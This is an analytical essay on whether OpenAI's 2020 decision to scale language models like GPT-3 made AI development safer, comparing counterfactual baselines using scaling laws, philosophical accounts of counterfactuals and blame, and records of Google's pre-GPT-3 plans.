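# What would have happened without the early scaling of AI: counterfactual baselines for judging the bet

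## The early-scaling bet and the argument for it

From about 2020, OpenAI and then other laboratories trained text-predicting AI models at a scale nobody had tried before. This decision, the early-scaling bet, was a gamble because many researchers doubted that size alone would pay off. OpenAI's chief executive later defended it partly on safety grounds. He argued that if very capable AI is coming anyway, it may be better to use the available computing power early and let progress come in steps than to leave it idle until someone uses all of it at once. Critics think the bet mainly brought dangerous systems closer. Neither side can prove its case from what happened, because both make claims about what would have happened if OpenAI had held back.

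### Language models, compute and scaling laws

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts its training text well. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that such a model can also write, by continuing text that a user supplies.

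The models at issue are transformers, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Many earlier translation systems processed a sentence one position at a time. A transformer uses attention, a mechanism that weighs how much each position in a text bears on the others, and it can do this for many positions at once. The work therefore divides well among chips running in parallel, which speeds up training. A laboratory with more chips could now use them to train a larger model.

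Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate it at about six operations per parameter per token. Two are for running the model forward (a multiplication and an addition), and four are for computing how to adjust the parameters. Training compute $C$ for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens is therefore $C \approx 6ND$.

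The same paper, mostly by OpenAI staff, is the main source of the idea of scaling laws. Its authors trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded the loss, a number that falls as a model's predictions improve. With enough data, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters:

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant that comes out of the fit. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. For compute, if the developer spends it in the best way, the exponent is about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. These are small returns on large outlays. But the trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off, which meant that a laboratory could estimate the effect of a much larger run before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of any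 extra compute should go into a larger model and relatively little into more data, a conclusion that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits with leading to models as large as GPT-3.

Scaling laws are fitted curves, and "law" is a strong word for them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local empirical models because their slopes can differ between experimental regimes. In early 2020, nobody knew whether the curve would hold for a model a hundred times larger or, if it did, what that model would be able to do.

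### GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the model, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula above gives about $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations, roughly ten times the training compute of T5-11B, Google's 2019 model. GPT-3's design was close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues altered the attention pattern and widened the training data, but mostly they made the same model much bigger. The only cost figures to hand are rough. Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, cites an estimate of $5 million for the compute and guesses at another $10 million for labour.

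GPT-3 was a step up because it needed so little to take on a new task. Until then, developers who wanted a model to answer questions or judge the mood of a review usually fine-tuned it, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that one task. GPT-3 could often do the task with an instruction and 10 to 100 examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning.

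GPT-2 had shown early signs of being able to do tasks from a prompt, without fine-tuning. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it scored 4 percent. GPT-3 scored 15 percent from an instruction alone and 30 percent with examples, still short of the 37 percent that a fine-tuned T5-11B reached. On TriviaQA, another quiz set, GPT-3 with examples scored 71 percent and beat the fine-tuned T5-11B by more than ten points. GPT-3 did badly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions and found that larger models tended to benefit more from examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, an outside survey of the field, likewise attributed the new behaviour to scale and noted that it was mostly absent in GPT-2. Brown and colleagues also found that loss departed at most slightly from the power law over two further orders of magnitude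 of compute.

### What people argued in 2020

The introduction to the GPT-3 paper argues for scaling on grounds of performance. Labelled data for every new task is expensive, fine-tuned models can learn accidental patterns in narrow datasets, and people learn most language tasks from an instruction or a couple of examples. Performance had kept improving as models grew, so a much larger model might be much better at learning in context.

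Many people disagreed beforehand. Some researchers concluded that adding orders of magnitude of hardware and data was the wrong path, because a recent doubling of model size had raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 then raised the record from 68 to 76 percent without examples and to 86 percent with them. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from the same month as the GPT-3 paper, the writer Gwern Branwen reported that the lack of diminishing returns had surprised most observers, himself included. Even so, the paper met with "much scoffing" when it appeared, Branwen wrote two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*.

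The word "overhang" entered the discussion of GPT-3 within two months, though Jones used it as a warning. On 27 July 2020 he defined an overhang as a period in which people could build transformative AI but have not, because nobody has realised it is possible. He estimated that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, and that GPT-3 had used chips worth about 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales for one quarter. He concluded that a project a hundred times larger, at $1 billion or more, was already plausible, and he expected GPT-3 to trigger such projects at Google, Facebook and elsewhere within months.

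It did not go that fast. Nine months later, in the discussion under the post, Jones wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He still believed companies could run AI projects on vastly larger budgets, but persuading the people who held those budgets had turned out to be much harder than he had thought.

Jones's estimates somewhat complicate the later safety argument. They put the cost of GPT-3 at about $15 million, or roughly 0.015 percent of what three companies spent in a year, so the model used up almost none of the overhang. If the bet reduced the overhang, it did so by leading others to spend more. Critics object to the bet for this same effect, since a race consists of rivals spending more.

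### Altman's argument of 2023

The best-known statement of the safety case came almost three years after GPT-3, and understanding it requires two terms. A timeline is the time left until AI reaches a stated level, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A short timeline doesn't have to mean a fast takeoff. *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but expect it to transform the world very slowly. A smooth takeoff can also be short. In the model reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson predicted that progress would be continuous but that AI would take only about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of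 human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

On 24 February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He set out four cases, with timelines short or long and takeoff slow or fast, and wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Altman gave two reasons for preferring short timelines. They seemed to make coordination easier, and they seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". He did not spell the second reason out, but it can be laid out in four steps:

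1. Computing power gets cheaper and more plentiful every year, whether or not AI developers use it.
2. If they leave it unused, the gap widens between the largest model anyone has trained and the largest that someone could train. Whoever then closes the gap makes a sudden jump.
3. Gradual progress gives researchers, governments and the public time to learn from each generation of models and adapt before the next.
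4. Scaling early keeps the gap small, and is therefore safer than scaling late.

The scaling laws illustrate the second step. Suppose compute grows a thousandfold. Three successive models, each with ten times the compute of the last, lower the loss by about 11 percent each time, or 29 percent in all. A single model that uses the whole increase at once lowers it by the same 29 percent. But the gradual route also produces two intermediate models that people can study, misuse on a small scale, regulate and repair.

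Each step is open to dispute. The first assumes that chip supply is independent of demand for AI, which is doubtful once AI companies are major chip customers. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) also argues that Altman's chip plans are hard to reconcile with wanting to keep the overhang small. On the third step, Altman himself expected even a transition that started slowly to go quickly in its final stages, when time would be most valuable.

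When a member of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, reposted the statement there, one reader suspected it was a rationalisation after the fact. The dates are consistent with that suspicion, which matters for judging why OpenAI scaled but doesn't affect whether the four steps are sound.

### Two meanings of "compute overhang"

Five days after Altman's statement, Stein-Perlman (2023) complained in *Taboo "compute overhang"* that the term had no agreed definition and that friends he had asked gave different answers. A reply to his post distinguishes two senses of the term.

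In the first, the overhang exists before AGI. Developers could buy and use more hardware for AI than they do now, so progress could jump once someone does. Stein-Perlman prefers a similar definition, in which there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

In the second sense, the overhang appears after AGI. The first AGI will probably use its compute inefficiently, and better algorithms, perhaps ones it develops itself, could then get far more intelligence from the same hardware. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* gives an older definition that also involves new algorithms suddenly using existing hardware far better.

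According to the reply, it is fairly obvious that shorter timelines mean a smaller overhang in the second sense, which may be what Altman meant. But the choice between scaling in 2020 and scaling later most directly affects idle hardware, so "hardware overhang" refers to the first sense from here on. Short timelines are less closely linked to a small overhang in this sense. If AGI arrived soon, using known methods and much less money than governments or companies could raise, a large overhang would have existed all along. Early scaling shrinks the overhang only if spending then stays close to what developers could afford.

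### The cost in calendar time

Hadshar and Lintz, two outsiders, give the fullest version of the argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023). They tried to write the case so that Altman would recognise it as his own, though neither fully accepted it. They break the argument into four claims: a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one; such a takeoff is more likely if timelines are short; time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it; and people can get through a short timeline with a slow takeoff safely. They felt least able to judge the last claim. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who commented on a draft of Altman's statement, also has a version of the argument.

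They support the second claim with arguments about coordination as well as hardware. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading laboratories, all Western and most openly concerned about AI risk, and training took so much compute that it was obvious who was doing it. All of this might change with time. On hardware, they say only that the overhang was plausibly lower then than it would be later, and they concede in a footnote that this might not hold if racing intensified. They also point out that a moratorium on large training runs would itself build up an overhang.

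Hadshar and Lintz acknowledge that if a slow takeoff were equally likely with short or long timelines, long timelines would be better, because people would have the same time during takeoff and more time before it. Short timelines are worth having only as a means to a slower takeoff, and the case for them fails if losing calendar time reduces safety more than a slower takeoff improves it.

A little notation helps here. Let $a$ be the number of months that the bet removes from the time before takeoff, $b$ the number it adds to takeoff, and $v$ the worth of one month of takeoff measured in ordinary months. The bet comes out ahead when

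$$v\,b > a$$

One reader of the post guessed that a pause in AI development would gain six months now but lose three later. On that guess, pressing on means $a = 6$ and $b = 3$, and it is worthwhile if a month of takeoff is worth more than two ordinary months. Another reader guessed that a month of takeoff is worth ten ordinary months for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Both readers were guessing offhand, but their numbers show how the argument could succeed. A third reader disputed $b$, objecting that companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff because its speed depends mostly on the technology. If $b$ is close to zero, the bet loses no matter how valuable the months of takeoff are.

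Both $a$ and $b$ are differences between actual history and an alternative one. If another company would have trained its own GPT-3 half a year later, OpenAI's decision took away little time and prevented little overhang. If the whole field would otherwise have waited five years, the decision may have done a great deal of both. Altman's statement calls short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination, and Hadshar and Lintz say what would have to be true for that to hold, but neither text says which alternative history to compare the 2020 choice with when judging whether it was safer.

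## Theory: five baselines and what each holds fixed

The question "What if OpenAI had not scaled early?" can mean at least five things, and the answer depends on who acts differently and which facts stay the same.

| Baseline | Who acts differently | What stays as it was | Whose decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One laboratory holds back | From early 2020, OpenAI trains no language model much larger than any that already exists | OpenAI's staff, money and earlier papers; the plans, budgets and beliefs of every other laboratory at that date | OpenAI's leadership in 2020 |
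| 2. That laboratory never exists | Nobody founds OpenAI in 2015 | The rest of the field as it stood in 2015; the people and money that went to OpenAI go elsewhere | OpenAI's founders and funders |
| 3. All leading laboratories hold back together | Every laboratory able to pay for a GPT-3 in 2020 agrees not to train one | Published research, chip supply in 2020, and everyone outside the agreement | The group's, or that of a government able to bind it |
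| 4. Scaling starts some years later | Nobody trains a much larger model for a set number of years, whatever the reason | The field up to 2020; afterwards it scales at the actual pace (no catch-up) or faster (catch-up) | No single actor's; it tests the timing |
| 5. Scaling without publication or release | OpenAI trains the same models but publishes nothing about them and gives nobody access | The training runs and what OpenAI learns from them | OpenAI's decisions to publish and release |

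In baseline 1, OpenAI holds back in 2020, but GPT-2 and the scaling-law paper are already public and any rival can act on them. In baseline 2, OpenAI never exists and neither is published, though some of the same people might have done similar work at Google or a university. A comparison with baseline 2 therefore includes any difference OpenAI made between 2015 and 2019, and it would be a mistake to attribute that difference to the 2020 decision.

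Baseline 3 fixes which parties wait but not for how long, since an outsider could end the wait. Baseline 4 fixes the length of the wait but not who waits or why.

In baseline 4, the safety case for the bet depends on the field making up some of the delay during takeoff. This follows from the earlier inequality $v\,b > a$, where $a$ is the months lost before takeoff, $b$ the months gained during it and $v$ the relative worth of a month of takeoff. With a four-year delay and no catch-up, everything happens 48 months later and takeoff lasts as long as before, so $a = 48$, $b = 0$, and the bet loses whatever $v$ is. If the field makes up half the delay before takeoff and half during it, takeoff starts 24 months late but ends on the original date, so $a = b = 24$ and the bet wins if a month of takeoff is worth more than an ordinary one. If the field makes up the whole delay before takeoff, $a$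 and $b$ are both zero, and starting early changes neither the time before takeoff nor the length of takeoff.

Baseline 5 assumes the models were trained but kept secret. Other companies could react only to what they had seen or heard about, so secrecy would have removed most of the bet's effect on their spending and therefore on the hardware overhang. It would also have removed a benefit Altman cites, the public's chance to get used to each generation of models.

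### Which alternative history is the relevant one?

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gives a standard philosophical account of such questions. On this account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some possible world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. The answer therefore depends on what "closer" means, which Lewis thinks varies with context. For example, if Caesar had commanded in Korea, it can be right to say that he would have used the atom bomb, holding fixed the weapons of the 1950s, or that he would have used catapults, holding fixed his own knowledge.

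Lewis's recipe for ordinary questions about a particular time is to keep the past exactly as it was until shortly before the event, make the smallest change that lets the event go differently, and let things run on from there under the actual laws of nature. The change has to come slightly before the event, because a match lying a foot from the striking surface has to travel that foot before it can be struck. For baseline 1, this means keeping the transformer, the chips and the scaling laws, and having a few people at OpenAI decide differently early enough to cancel the run.

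Under this recipe, baseline 1 keeps the evidence for scaling and changes only OpenAI's decision. That excludes arguments such as "OpenAI would have held back only if scaling had looked hopeless, so nobody else would have scaled either." Lewis calls this back-tracking, because it rewrites the past to explain the change. In his example, Jim quarrelled with Jack yesterday and is too proud to ask him for help. One can argue that if Jim did ask today, there must have been no quarrel, so Jack would help. But we normally keep the quarrel and conclude that Jack would refuse.

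On Lewis's account, how closely a counterfactual history resembles ours later on counts for little or nothing in deciding whether it is the closest one. A history in which Google quickly trains its own GPT-3 is therefore not the closest just because it ends up looking most like ours. Lewis answers an objection of this kind with the case of Nixon pressing the nuclear button. A world in which the signal fizzles out in the wire resembles ours far more than one with a nuclear war, yet if the button worked, pressing it would have started a war. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, proposes a related restriction: a fact that two worlds share makes them closer only if it has the same explanation in both. If Google built its later large models in response to GPT-3, one can't simply carry those models over into a history without GPT-3.

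By this standard, baseline 1 is close to actual history. Baseline 3 is further from it, since several rival companies have to change course at once. Baseline 4 is incomplete without a cause for the delay, because a chip shortage, a treaty and a general failure to notice the scaling laws would each leave a different amount of idle hardware and different people ready to use it.

The claim that someone else would have scaled AI also needs careful wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've". The first follows from the fact that Kennedy was killed, while the second requires another assassin, or someone ready to become one. Replaceability is a claim of the second kind, so the existence of large models does not establish it.

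### When either of two laboratories would have been enough

Suppose laboratories A and B are both about to train a model like GPT-3, and either model alone would start the same race at the same time. The race would still happen if one laboratory held back, but not if both did. Each laboratory can therefore truthfully say that its own decision changed nothing, even though the two together caused the race. This is called overdetermination, which means that an effect has more than one sufficient cause.

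The philosopher Derek Parfit changed his mind about such cases. In his example, two men shoot him at the same time, and either shot alone would kill him. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he called it a mistake to consider only the effects of a single act. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson 2004) reports that Parfit looked instead for the smallest set of acts such that the victim would not have been harmed if nobody had performed any of them. Belonging to that set could make an act wrong even if the act alone harmed no one.

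Four years later, in the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew his claim that judging one person's act sometimes requires appealing to what a group does together. What you do is "part of the circumstances" when I ask what I should do, but not when I ask what we should do. Both questions are legitimate, and two people can each do the best they can given what the other does, yet together do worse than they could have. Baseline 1 corresponds to the "I" question and baseline 3 to the "we" question, so OpenAI can pass against baseline 1 while the field fails against baseline 3.

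Parfit also explains when acting alone makes sense. If holding back has no downside, even a slight chance that enough others will do the same is a reason to do it. If holding back alone would make things worse, for example by handing the lead to a less careful rival, the decision depends on how likely the others are to follow. Much of the argument about racing concerns which of these situations the laboratories were in.

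Whether baseline 3 is a fair standard depends on how hard it would have been to coordinate. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish die out if ten or more overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does the same, and each is right that abstaining alone would not have saved the fish. Each fisherman's individual blame is close to zero, but Friedenberg and Halpern hold that the group is quite blameworthy if the fishermen could easily have agreed on limits, and much less so if, say, they had no common language.

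The real case was less symmetrical than A and B, because OpenAI went first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who take aim together. One fires, and the other, seeing this, doesn't. The one who fired caused the death even though the victim would have died anyway. OpenAI may likewise have caused the race that followed GPT-3, even if a race would probably have happened anyway. The safety argument depends on how much earlier the race began because of OpenAI, rather than on whether OpenAI caused it. Petersson quotes Lewis as finding no determinate answer to how much delay turns one event into another, so it is better to estimate how many months later a race would have begun without the early-scaling bet than to ask whether it would have been "the same" race.

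### Sharing out a joint effect

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, is a way of dividing a joint effect among those who produced it. Imagine the actors joining one at a time, credit each with the change that occurs when it joins, and average over every possible order. With $n$ actors, and $v(S)$ the effect when only the members of group $S$ act, actor $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

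When either of two laboratories could produce the result alone, $v$ is 0 if neither acts and 1 otherwise. Whichever joins first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages one half over the two orders. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, applies the same method to Newton and Leibniz, who each invented calculus and so each made no difference by the simple test. He also imagines ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, where the first release causes all 10 million units of damage. The simple test attributes none of the damage to any of them, while the Shapley value attributes a million units to each.

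Shapley shares always add up to the total, and equivalent actors get equal shares. Simple counterfactual effects can add up to less than the total, as here, or to more, as when two donors are both indispensable and each is credited with the whole result. Christiano applies a similar check to claims about AI progress, requiring that credited effects not exceed the total variation. The Shapley value's properties make it attractive for looking back. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses it to allocate responsibility for outcomes that have already happened.

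The Shapley value is a much less reliable guide to what to do. In Sempere's example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs both sums and yields 15 units of good, while separate projects yield 10 units per donor. If both maximise their counterfactual effect, they may end up funding P, for 15 units in all. If they maximise their Shapley values instead, they choose the separate projects and produce 20 units, because each one's share of P is only 7.5. But suppose Bob has already paid for his half of P. Alice can now add 15 units by completing it or 10 by going elsewhere. If she still counts her share of P as 7.5, she goes elsewhere and the world is 5 units worse off. To avoid this, she should treat Bob's payment as fixed, which makes her Shapley value equal to her counterfactual effect. A laboratory deciding in 2020 would likewise have had to work out which of its rivals' plans were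 settled and which it could still influence.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes a formal version of this problem. When blame is assigned by Shapley value, an agent can receive more of it after switching to a policy with better results, while everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. Assigning blame by marginal contribution never has this effect, but it can assign too much blame in total, or very little where agents need to coordinate.

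The shares also depend on how one counts the actors. In 2020 Google's parent company owned two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. If any one of Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI would have been enough on its own, OpenAI's share is one third. Counting the first two as a single actor raises it to one half, though the facts are the same. The calculation also needs a value for every possible combination of actors. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, conclude that nobody ever has that much information in development aid. Anyone estimating these values for AI laboratories has only one actual history to work from.

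### Three laboratories and a waiting time

So far we have assumed that replacement is certain and immediate. More realistically, each laboratory has some chance of scaling in any given period. Suppose A, B and C would scale independently, at constant rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 a year. The rates add up to 1 a year, and the expected wait until one of them scales is one divided by that sum, or one year.

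| Absent | Combined rate of the rest | Expected wait (years) | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.0 | 1.00 | – |
| A | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| A, B and C | 0 | never | unlimited |

The delays from removing A, B and C one at a time add up to 1.68 years, but if all three are removed, scaling never happens. For A and B alone, the separate delays add up to 1.43 years, but removing both delays scaling by four years. Each laboratory looks fairly unimportant because the others would still scale without it. Multiplying an estimate made against baseline 1 by the number of laboratories therefore doesn't give an answer for baseline 3.

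The answer "never" comes only from assuming that there is nobody else. If we add a fringe of other companies and governments with a combined rate of 0.05 a year, the wait without A, B and C becomes 20 years, so the three together bring scaling forward by about 19 years. Their Shapley shares are 7.1, 6.3 and 5.7 years, yet removing A alone would delay scaling by only about ten months. Either figure could be quoted as "A's effect", but they measure different things, and using one in place of the other would give an error of a factor of eight.

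Constant, independent rates are a simplification. Cheaper chips would raise all of them over time, and a published success by one laboratory would immediately raise the others'. The second effect makes it hard to use evidence about imitators, because how quickly rivals followed GPT-3 reflects their rates after seeing it, and baseline 1 requires the rates they would have had without it.

### Judging by what was known in 2020

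In the same example, the estimate of A's effect depends on when it is made. Before anyone has scaled, removing A would delay scaling by one year on average. If A then scales first, B and C would have needed another two years on average from that point, so A brought scaling forward by two years. The earlier figure is half as large because A had only an even chance of being first.

Parfit separates the two kinds of judgement. An act is objectively right if it is what one ought to do knowing all the relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what one ought to do given what one has reason to believe. He imagines ten miners trapped together by a flood, equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing gate 1 saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing gate 2 does the opposite, and closing gate 3 saves nine either way. One should close gate 3, since closing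 either of the others saves only five on average. This choice is still certain to be objectively wrong, because closing either gate 1 or gate 2 would have saved all ten.

The outcome of the early-scaling bet does not show whether the decision was reasonable or reckless. That depends on what OpenAI's leadership could reasonably have believed in early 2020, before anyone had seen what a model of GPT-3's size could do. To judge whether the bet made the world safer, we can also use later evidence about chips, rivals and algorithms.

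Friedenberg and Halpern, building on work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, start from the agent's own estimate of how much more likely its act made the outcome than an alternative would have. They reduce the blame according to how much more the alternative would have cost. But they also let an assessor substitute the beliefs the agent ought to have had, as we do with a drunk driver who felt safe. "Someone else will do it anyway" is a convenient belief for a laboratory that wants to go ahead, so an assessor has reason to check it against what OpenAI could have known of its rivals' plans. The fishermen's prediction came true because they all acted on it, so the belief's coming true is not enough to excuse everyone who held it.

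## Records and testimony: whether Google would have scaled anyway

Google was the company most likely to take OpenAI's place. It had invented the transformer, it designed its own AI chips, and few companies had data centres as large. Baseline 1 assumes that only OpenAI holds back, so it requires estimating what Google would have done without the example of GPT-3. The best evidence is what Google's researchers planned and built before GPT-3 appeared at the end of May 2020, because later models may have been responses to GPT-3 and later recollections may be biased by hindsight.

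### Shazeer's plan of 2018

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, worked at Google Brain in 2018. In *Hot Chips Keynote*, Shazeer (2025) showed a chip-design conference some of his slides from that time. They compare two transformers trained on Wikipedia without the article on Abraham Lincoln. Given only the title "Abraham Lincoln", a model with 33 million parameters called him "an American voodoo activist". A model with 5 billion parameters wrote a fluent, plausible biography, but with the wrong birthday and a college he never attended. Shazeer described the samples as mildly cherry-picked.

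The slides then list the usual reasons for keeping language models small, with a mocking reply to each. If a large model generalises badly, the training set is too small, and the web holds trillions of words. If the model is too slow, the computer is too slow. If it doesn't fit in memory, the developer needs Mesh-TensorFlow, software from Shazeer's team that splits one model across many processors.

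Shazeer then worked out how fast a computer he needed, using the same rule of six operations per parameter per token that Kaplan and colleagues later used. A billion parameters trained on a billion tokens take $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Doing that in a day requires about $7 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second, which he rounded up to $10^{14}$ and matched to one of Google's cloud TPUs (its AI chips), at a rent of $1.35 an hour. He wanted a hundred times as many parameters and a hundred times as many tokens, in a week:

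$$\frac{6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{11}}{604{,}800 \text{ seconds}} \approx 10^{17} \text{ operations per second}$$

That is about a thousand cloud TPUs working as one machine. His next slide reads "So build a supercomputer".

The planned run would have taken $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. GPT-3 had 1.75 times as many parameters and three times as many tokens, so it took a little over five times the compute. Shazeer's machine would have needed about 36 days to train GPT-3. By the scaling law for compute, a fivefold increase lowers the loss by about 8 percent. The planned run falls between GPT-3 and the next largest model in the GPT-3 paper, which had 13 billion parameters and took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Google's model would have been weaker than GPT-3 but similar in kind, and Google could have had it in 2019.

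Shazeer chose which old slides to revive, and he followed them with one titled "I Told You So". But Google's Mesh-TensorFlow paper, published in November 2018, supports him on the main point, since it describes transformers with up to 5 billion parameters. The slides are good evidence that a senior researcher at Google wanted to do the larger run and knew how, but they can't establish that Google ever approved it.

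Shazeer proposed to train the model on general text first and then fine-tune it for many tasks, an approach he credited to Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI. Their work still exists in baseline 1, but in baseline 2, where nobody founds OpenAI, Google would have had to find the idea some other way.

### What Google and DeepMind built

Google and DeepMind published the sizes of their models, but often long after training, so the table lists training and publication dates separately. A sparse model's parameter count greatly overstates its compute, because each token passes through only a small part of the network.

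| Work | Largest model (parameters) | Trained | Made public | Begun before GPT-3 appeared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh-TensorFlow (Google) | 5 billion | 2018 | November 2018 | Yes |
| T5 (Google) | 11 billion | By October 2019 | October 2019 | Yes |
| Meena (Google) | 2.6 billion | By January 2020 | January 2020 | Yes |
| GShard (Google) | 600 billion, sparse | By June 2020 | June 2020 | Almost certainly |
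| Switch (Google) | 1.6 trillion, sparse | By January 2021 | January 2021 | Unclear |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | November–December 2020 | December 2021 | Unclear |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | By January 2022 | Announced May 2021, paper January 2022 | The chatbot project yes, this size unclear |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | By April 2022 | April 2022 | No sign of it |

Google had the hardware before GPT-3. It trained Meena, a chatbot, for 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores with a combined rated speed of about $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second. This was roughly the supercomputer on Shazeer's slide. At half its rated speed, it could have carried out his plan in eleven days and trained GPT-3 in about two months. Google later trained LaMDA, Meena's successor, for 58 days on the same number of cores, using slightly more compute than GPT-3 had used.

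Google was also willing to pay for large runs. T5-11B, finished by October 2019, took about a tenth of GPT-3's compute, or half of what Shazeer had asked for. But Google used that compute on a model a ninth the size of the one he proposed, trained on much more text and intended for fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tuned T5 as intended would not have noticed whether it could learn a task from examples in its input, the ability that made GPT-3 a surprise.

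GShard, a translation system, appeared a month after the GPT-3 paper, too soon to have been a response, so Google was already scaling up in a different way. Shazeer's slides describe his earlier work on sparse models as giving more parameters without more computation, and GShard and Switch, which he co-wrote, took that idea much further. GShard's largest run lasted four days on 2,048 cores, so it used at most a seventh of GPT-3's compute even if the cores ran at full speed. Switch had 1.6 trillion parameters but did less arithmetic per token than T5-11B. Google was building models that needed less compute and served different purposes, so parameter counts alone would give the false impression that it overtook OpenAI within five weeks.

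DeepMind's Gopher is harder to interpret. It was published eighteen months after GPT-3, but its training began only about six months after GPT-3 appeared. DeepMind could have prepared such a run in six months, or it could equally have been working towards one already. Ben Cottier, who later studied how models like GPT-3 spread, estimated that GPT-3 hastened work on large language models at both DeepMind and Google. Google's PaLM took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, eight times as many as GPT-3, but it came out in 2022, too late to show much about what Google would have done without GPT-3.

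The table also contains evidence against the view that Google would have scaled anyway. In the roughly eighteen months between Shazeer's plan and GPT-3, Google did not train a dense (non-sparse) model anywhere near 100 billion parameters. Suppose, as in the three-laboratory example, that Google had a constant chance of starting in any given period. The probability of eighteen months without a run is then about 5 percent if the expected wait was six months, 22 percent if it was one year, and 47 percent if it was two years. The gap therefore makes it unlikely that Google was about to scale throughout that period, but it fits an expected wait of a year or two quite well. Google's chance of starting was probably rising, since TPUs were improving and the scaling-law paper came out in January 2020. If so, Google was closer to acting in May 2020 than its record up to then suggests.

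### Why Google had not done it by 2020

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has conceded that the company "messed up" after publishing the transformer paper. Speaking at Stanford in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025), he said Google had underinvested for several years, had not taken the technology seriously enough and "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute". He said it had also been too scared to release chatbots to people, because they say dumb things. OpenAI "ran with it", which he called a super smart insight, and he noted that some of the people responsible, such as Ilya Sutskever, had come from Google.

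Brin's admission went against his own interest, which makes it more credible than a boast. But he was speaking offhand, eight years after the paper, and he had given up his executive post at Google's parent company in December 2019, some months before GPT-3. In the same answer, he said that Google had been developing its own chips for about twelve years and had long invested heavily in data centres. The two statements are compatible, since Google bought a great deal of computing power but was slow to devote a large share of it to one language model.

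Part of the explanation may be how Google Brain shared out its chips. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shazeer recalled that basically everyone at Google Brain had one credit for chips, and that researchers could pool their credits. He liked this system because people who have to talk a manager into giving them chips have little reason to admit that an idea is failing. Though he didn't draw this conclusion himself, the system had a drawback for a project like his, because a great many colleagues would have to give up their own experiments to free a whole supercomputer for one run. He contrasted it with Gemini, Google's later family of models, where the leadership mostly decides who gets the chips.

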